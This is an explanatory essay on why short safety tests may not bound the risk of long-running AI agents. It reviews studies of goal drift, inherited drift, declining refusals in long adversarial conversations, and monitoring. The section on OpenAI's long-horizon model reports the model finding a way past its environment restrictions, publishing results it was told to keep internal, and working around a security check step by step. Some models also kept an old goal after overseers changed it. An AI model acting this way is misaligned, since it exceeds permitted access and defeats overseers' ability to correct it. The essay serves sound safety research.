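Notes carried from one conversation to the next are only part of what builds up around a model. Companies now let agents work for hours or days on a single task, and the context fills with the agent's own actions, the results of its tools and its notes to itself. Safety tests are usually much shorter. A developer who wants to release such an agent therefore has to argue from short tests to long runs, and the simplest argument has three steps:

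1. The agent did nothing harmful in short tests.
2. A longer context adds nothing new, because the weights already determine what the agent can do and tends to do.
3. Therefore the agent will do nothing harmful on long runs.

The second step applies the assumption that prompting only brings out what the weights already hold to the agent's accumulated context, most of which nobody wrote as a prompt. On the fixed-function reading, the assumption is true but doesn't help, because the context at step 8,000 may include a record of thousands of earlier steps, and no 200-step test contains such a record. The argument needs the stronger claim that the agent behaves in much the same way whatever has built up in its context. That claim can fail without the agent gaining any new ability, for example if an agent that could have deleted a customer's files at step 1 becomes more likely to do so later.

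### Two ways for the risk to grow

Suppose an agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, whatever has gone before. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Over 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one harmful act is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The agent hasn't changed along the way. It has only had more opportunities.

Now suppose the per-step chance starts at the same value but doubles after every 2,000 steps because something in the growing context affects the agent. The five blocks of 2,000 steps contribute 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32 expected harmful acts, for a total of 0.62. The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − e^(−0.62) ≈ 46%.

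The conclusion fails even in the first case, although only the second contradicts the assumption. A developer who runs 100 tests of 200 steps each has an 82% chance of seeing no harmful act with either agent, because the two behave identically for the first 2,000 steps.

More testing helps with the first case. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event never occurs in n independent trials, its rate is probably below 3/n. To show that the risk over 10,000 steps is below 1%, the developer needs a rate below one in a million per step, and so about 3 million steps without a harmful act. That could be 15,000 runs of 200 steps or 300 runs of 10,000 steps, but the short runs bound the long-run risk only if the rate per step stays constant, an assumption that isn't necessary with the long runs.

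### Do mistakes become more frequent as a task goes on?

Harmful acts are so rare that their rate is hard to measure, but ordinary failures are common. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve to an agent's success rate against task length. The length at which the agent succeeds half the time is its *50% time horizon*. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

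To explain these curves, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of task length, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of four-hour ones.

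Ord has since given this up. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve and found that every model's failure rate falls as a task goes on. If the same held for harmful acts, short tests would overstate the danger of long runs, and the bounding argument would be cautious.

However, the same curve can arise when no failure rate falls. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of half its tasks and a 10% chance in each minute of the other half. It succeeds on 47% of 20-minute tasks. A single constant rate would predict 22% success at 40 minutes, but the mixture gives 34%, because the longer tasks it completes are nearly all of the easy kind. The average failure rate therefore seems to decline even though each task's rate is constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao,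 2026) proves more generally that, for the kinds of curve that Hamilton and METR fit, no measurement of success against length, however precise, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

If tasks differ a great deal, repeated runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together, and they often do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Zhao uses this agreement between runs to separate differences among tasks from changes within them. For all five leading models in METR's older data, the estimates point to a rate that rises with length. In the newer data, the result depends on where the human times came from. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of ten leading models showed a clear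 rise.

Even a clear rise would have two possible explanations. The agent might fail more often as it goes on, or a task that takes a person twice as long might be more than twice as hard for an agent. Only an experiment that runs the same task at several lengths can distinguish these explanations, and METR's data include no such experiment.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran such an experiment with a task simple enough to extend indefinitely. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model gets one word and must add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best open model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

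Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy still fell over successive turns. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting value, so length alone lowered it. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

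This is direct evidence that accumulated context can raise an agent's error rate, at least in models that answer immediately. The task is artificial, and a wrong sum isn't a harmful act. The model also didn't learn anything new, since the record of past mistakes apparently worked like bad examples in a few-shot prompt. But a ten-turn test would have missed most of the effect.

### Holding a goal for a hundred thousand tokens

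*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The model manages the portfolio, and its system message sets a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, which represents three months of trading, it gets a budget and a list of shares. The profitable companies have high emissions and the clean ones grow slowly, so it can't pursue both profit and low emissions. News articles and investor emails press it to change course without telling it to.

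The main score compares each run with a run without pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score is 0.2. Movement towards the goal counts as zero, so random differences between the two runs can only raise the average. Each test used 20 runs per model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

All four drifted over 30 steps of contrary emails when the system message simply stated the goal. Scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to make money. Adding a reminder to the system message that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed nearly all of the drift.

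In a second, harder test, the system message told the agent to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size and then to cut emissions for good. The first phase lasted up to 64 steps, and the longest came to more than 90,000 tokens. All the models drifted more after a longer first phase, though by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini had already drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong shares in 240 runs, and its only lapses were small failures to sell wrong shares it already held. If those 240 runs are treated as one sample, the rule of thumb puts the chance of a lapse in buying below about 1 in 80 per run. That limit is still far above the rates that matter for rare harms.

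To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions doesn't explain much. Then they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test were generally the most affected. They conclude that agents become more prone to *pattern-matching*, or continuing whatever they have been doing, as the context grows.

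They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Another problem is that an agent that copies random strings can't operate the trading tools and gets the maximum drift score, even though it has stopped working altogether and hasn't adopted another goal. The repeated token is also unusually easy to ignore, so the first test may underestimate the effect of 90,000 tokens of ordinary business.

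Still, pattern-matching fits the results well. Under pressure alone, an agent can stay on course by repeating its first action. After a change of phase, it has to stop following the pattern set by dozens of its own earlier actions, which were all correct when it took them. A short test would contain few such actions, so the agent would have little pattern to break.

### Taking over another agent's drift

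Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. Over 30 steps of pressure, with ten runs each, these models showed only minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted. A developer with only this result could reasonably think that better models had solved goal drift.

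They then gave each model a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and let it take over for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably. In a harder version, with a 32-step first phase and a change of goal in the transcript, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

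The drift in the harder version was often mild, with models putting new money into the right shares but failing to sell the wrong ones that GPT-4o mini had left them. In some cases they may have been unsure whether they had to sell. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly in the system message that the budget included existing holdings, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to perfect, though most other models improved only slightly or not at all. The takeover test under pressure also used a single drifted transcript, and a different one might have given a different ranking.

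Two of their other tests bear on the bounding argument. In one, they changed the goal in the system message after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old goal. This matters to a developer who needs to correct a running agent, and a test that begins with the final instructions can't show it.

The other was a short, direct test of obedience. The system message set one goal, the first user message demanded the opposite, and the agent then traded for ten steps. The two GPT-5 models followed the system message every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet it was among the models that most readily inherited drift. The Gemini models nearly always followed the user, yet they handled a change of goal in the system message without difficulty. So this test poorly predicted whether a model would hold its goal in a long run.

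The inherited drift was less common in a simulated emergency room, where the agent's goal was to see insured patients before uninsured ones but it was under pressure to see the sickest first. Most models returned to the assigned goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than running a portfolio. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recover better. But agents increasingly work from material that other agents wrote, and a test in which each agent starts with a clean record doesn't cover that situation.

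### Refusals in long contexts

Context length also affects how often models refuse harmful requests, which matters more than drift in a trading simulation, but the effect has no consistent direction. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on harmful agent tasks from AgentHarm, a standard test, with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material added to the context. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate began at about 80% and fell, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract and to about half its starting level according to the results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high throughout.

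With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok refused less often but scored zero even on harmless tasks, so the lower refusal rate didn't make it more dangerous in this test. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. Because the padding was irrelevant to the request, the results show that length alone can change an agent's behaviour. A refusal rate from a short test can therefore be too high or too low.

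The decline is more regular in conversations where someone keeps pushing for harmful answers. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to roughly 45% by the eleventh turn, and it kept falling past the length of the shorter tests. After 30 or 40 turns, an automatic classifier rated at least about half of the simulated user's messages safe, but the model's replies didn't recover. This suggests that the model's earlier concessions, still in the context, made further ones more likely. The paper doesn't attribute the decline to accumulated context alone, since a message that looks harmless to a classifier can still serve a harmful aim indirectly.

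### What OpenAI found in use

The evidence discussed so far comes from experiments designed to produce failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that came up in ordinary work. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. It paused access after the model behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

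In one incident, the model spent about an hour looking for a way past the restrictions on its test environment, whereas earlier models had given up. It found one and published its results outside the company, although it had been told to share them only internally. The task's public rules did call for publication, so the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. In another incident, a security check blocked the model, and it worked around the check in a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone.

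Both causes from the step example seem to have contributed. Even if an agent doesn't change during a run, it has many more chances to find a gap if it tries for an hour than if it stops at the first obstacle. A test that ended after half an hour would have found no breach. OpenAI also reports that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, a change that comes with the growing context. After the company trained the model to remember them, the model "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (runs). The effect of a long context therefore depends on the agent's training, and a developer can reduce the effect without limiting how long the agent works.

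OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and argues that an evaluation should match the length of real runs as well as their content. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is a rough check, because a replayed run doesn't always repeat the original misbehaviour. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It published no rates from before or after the changes, so outsiders can't work out how much safer the model became. The account is still important evidence, because a leading developer's tests of its own model failed to predict the behaviour.

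### How far present tests reach

Tests as long as real use are hard to run, and even measurements of ability alone become unreliable at long durations. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its time-horizon chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the enlarged suite has 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR had already described the suite as nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks.

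A 16-hour horizon also refers to the time a person would need, not the time the agent worked. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a suite of "long" tasks may contain much shorter runs than its name implies. A large batch of small jobs doesn't make a long task either. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the later problems don't depend on the earlier ones.

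Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that one method of correcting for this would cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

The gap at high reliability is more serious for safety. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Even a 1% failure rate is a thousand times higher than the 1-in-100,000 rate in the step example, although the first is per task and the second is per step.

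METR runs each task six times, so its 31 longest tasks produce 186 runs per model. If evaluators searched all 186 runs for harmful acts and found none, the rule of thumb would put the risk per run below about 1.6%, assuming the runs were independent and resembled real use. A company that starts 10,000 long runs a day could still see up to about 160 harmful ones each day.

### Ways to limit the risk

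Developers have several ways to set a bound on long runs, and each replaces the claim that context adds nothing with a narrower assumption:

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests as long as real use | Test runs resemble real ones in content as well as length | Runs of days or weeks, and about 300 clean ones to show a risk below 1% per run |
| A limit on how much text the agent can read | The amount of text matters more than what it contains | Earlier work drops out of the context |
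| Fresh starts from the original instructions | Nothing that would shift the agent survives in its notes or files | The agent repeats work |
| Review of stored memory | The reviewer can recognise a note that would change behaviour | Time and delay at every review |
| A safety margin | The risk grows no faster than the margin allows | The agent stops earlier than it needs to |
| Monitoring of the whole run | The monitor notices a harmful sequence in time to stop it | False alarms and interruptions |

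Full-length tests require the weakest assumption about the agent, because any effect of the context can appear during the test. They also fit the European code's requirement that evaluators match the way people will use a model. But length alone isn't enough. A real run includes strangers' emails, web pages, other agents' transcripts and corrections from the user, and a week-long test on clean, consistent material may miss the problems these inputs cause.

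In theory, limiting an agent's context makes its long-run behavior easier to test. The weights are fixed, so the agent's next action depends only on the text it can read. If that text never exceeds 50,000 tokens, testers can easily produce contexts as long as any the agent will see in a month-long run. But they would also have to produce the right contents. GPT-4o mini drifted after 16 steps of its own trading, and two pieces of reckless financial advice were enough to shift Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scaffold that deletes the oldest text also has to keep repeating the instructions, because it may delete them too.

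Fresh starts address only the second cause of risk. In the step example, restarting the agent every 2,000 steps keeps the rate at its initial value and lowers the risk over 10,000 steps from 46% to 9.5%. More frequent restarts wouldn't lower it further. Restarts may also make the agent perform much worse, since GPT-6 Astra scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3 under the harness that made it rely on its own notes. Better notes reduce this loss, but they also bring back some of what the restart was meant to remove.

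Reviewing the notes is the obvious remedy but the least tested of these methods. A reviewer would probably catch a plan to evade a restriction, but could more easily miss a note of a changed opinion or a portfolio full of the wrong shares. Several of the models that Menon and colleagues tested left such a portfolio largely unchanged. A reviewer therefore has to read the agent's notes and also check the state of its work against its original instructions.

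Safety margins are easy to state, and METR already proposes one for improvements in elicitation, but it is hard to choose their size for long runs. In the rising-rate example, the average risk per step over 10,000 steps is 6.2 times the rate in the first 2,000, so multiplying the measured rate by ten would be enough. Over 20,000 steps the average is about 102 times the initial rate, and the same margin is too small by a factor of ten. A margin therefore works only for runs not much longer than those somebody has tested. The 20-fold disagreement over METR's 99% horizon shows how far apart reasonable extrapolations can be.

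Monitoring helps with both causes. If a monitor stopped nine in ten harmful acts, the 46% risk would fall to about 6%, and the 9.5% risk to about 1%. Combining monitoring with fresh starts would also bring the rising-rate agent's risk down to about 1%. But the monitor's success rate would have to be measured in full-length tests, because a monitor that reads the whole run has to find the relevant steps in the same long record that made the agent forget its instructions. If the monitor is also a language model, its accuracy may fall as the record grows.
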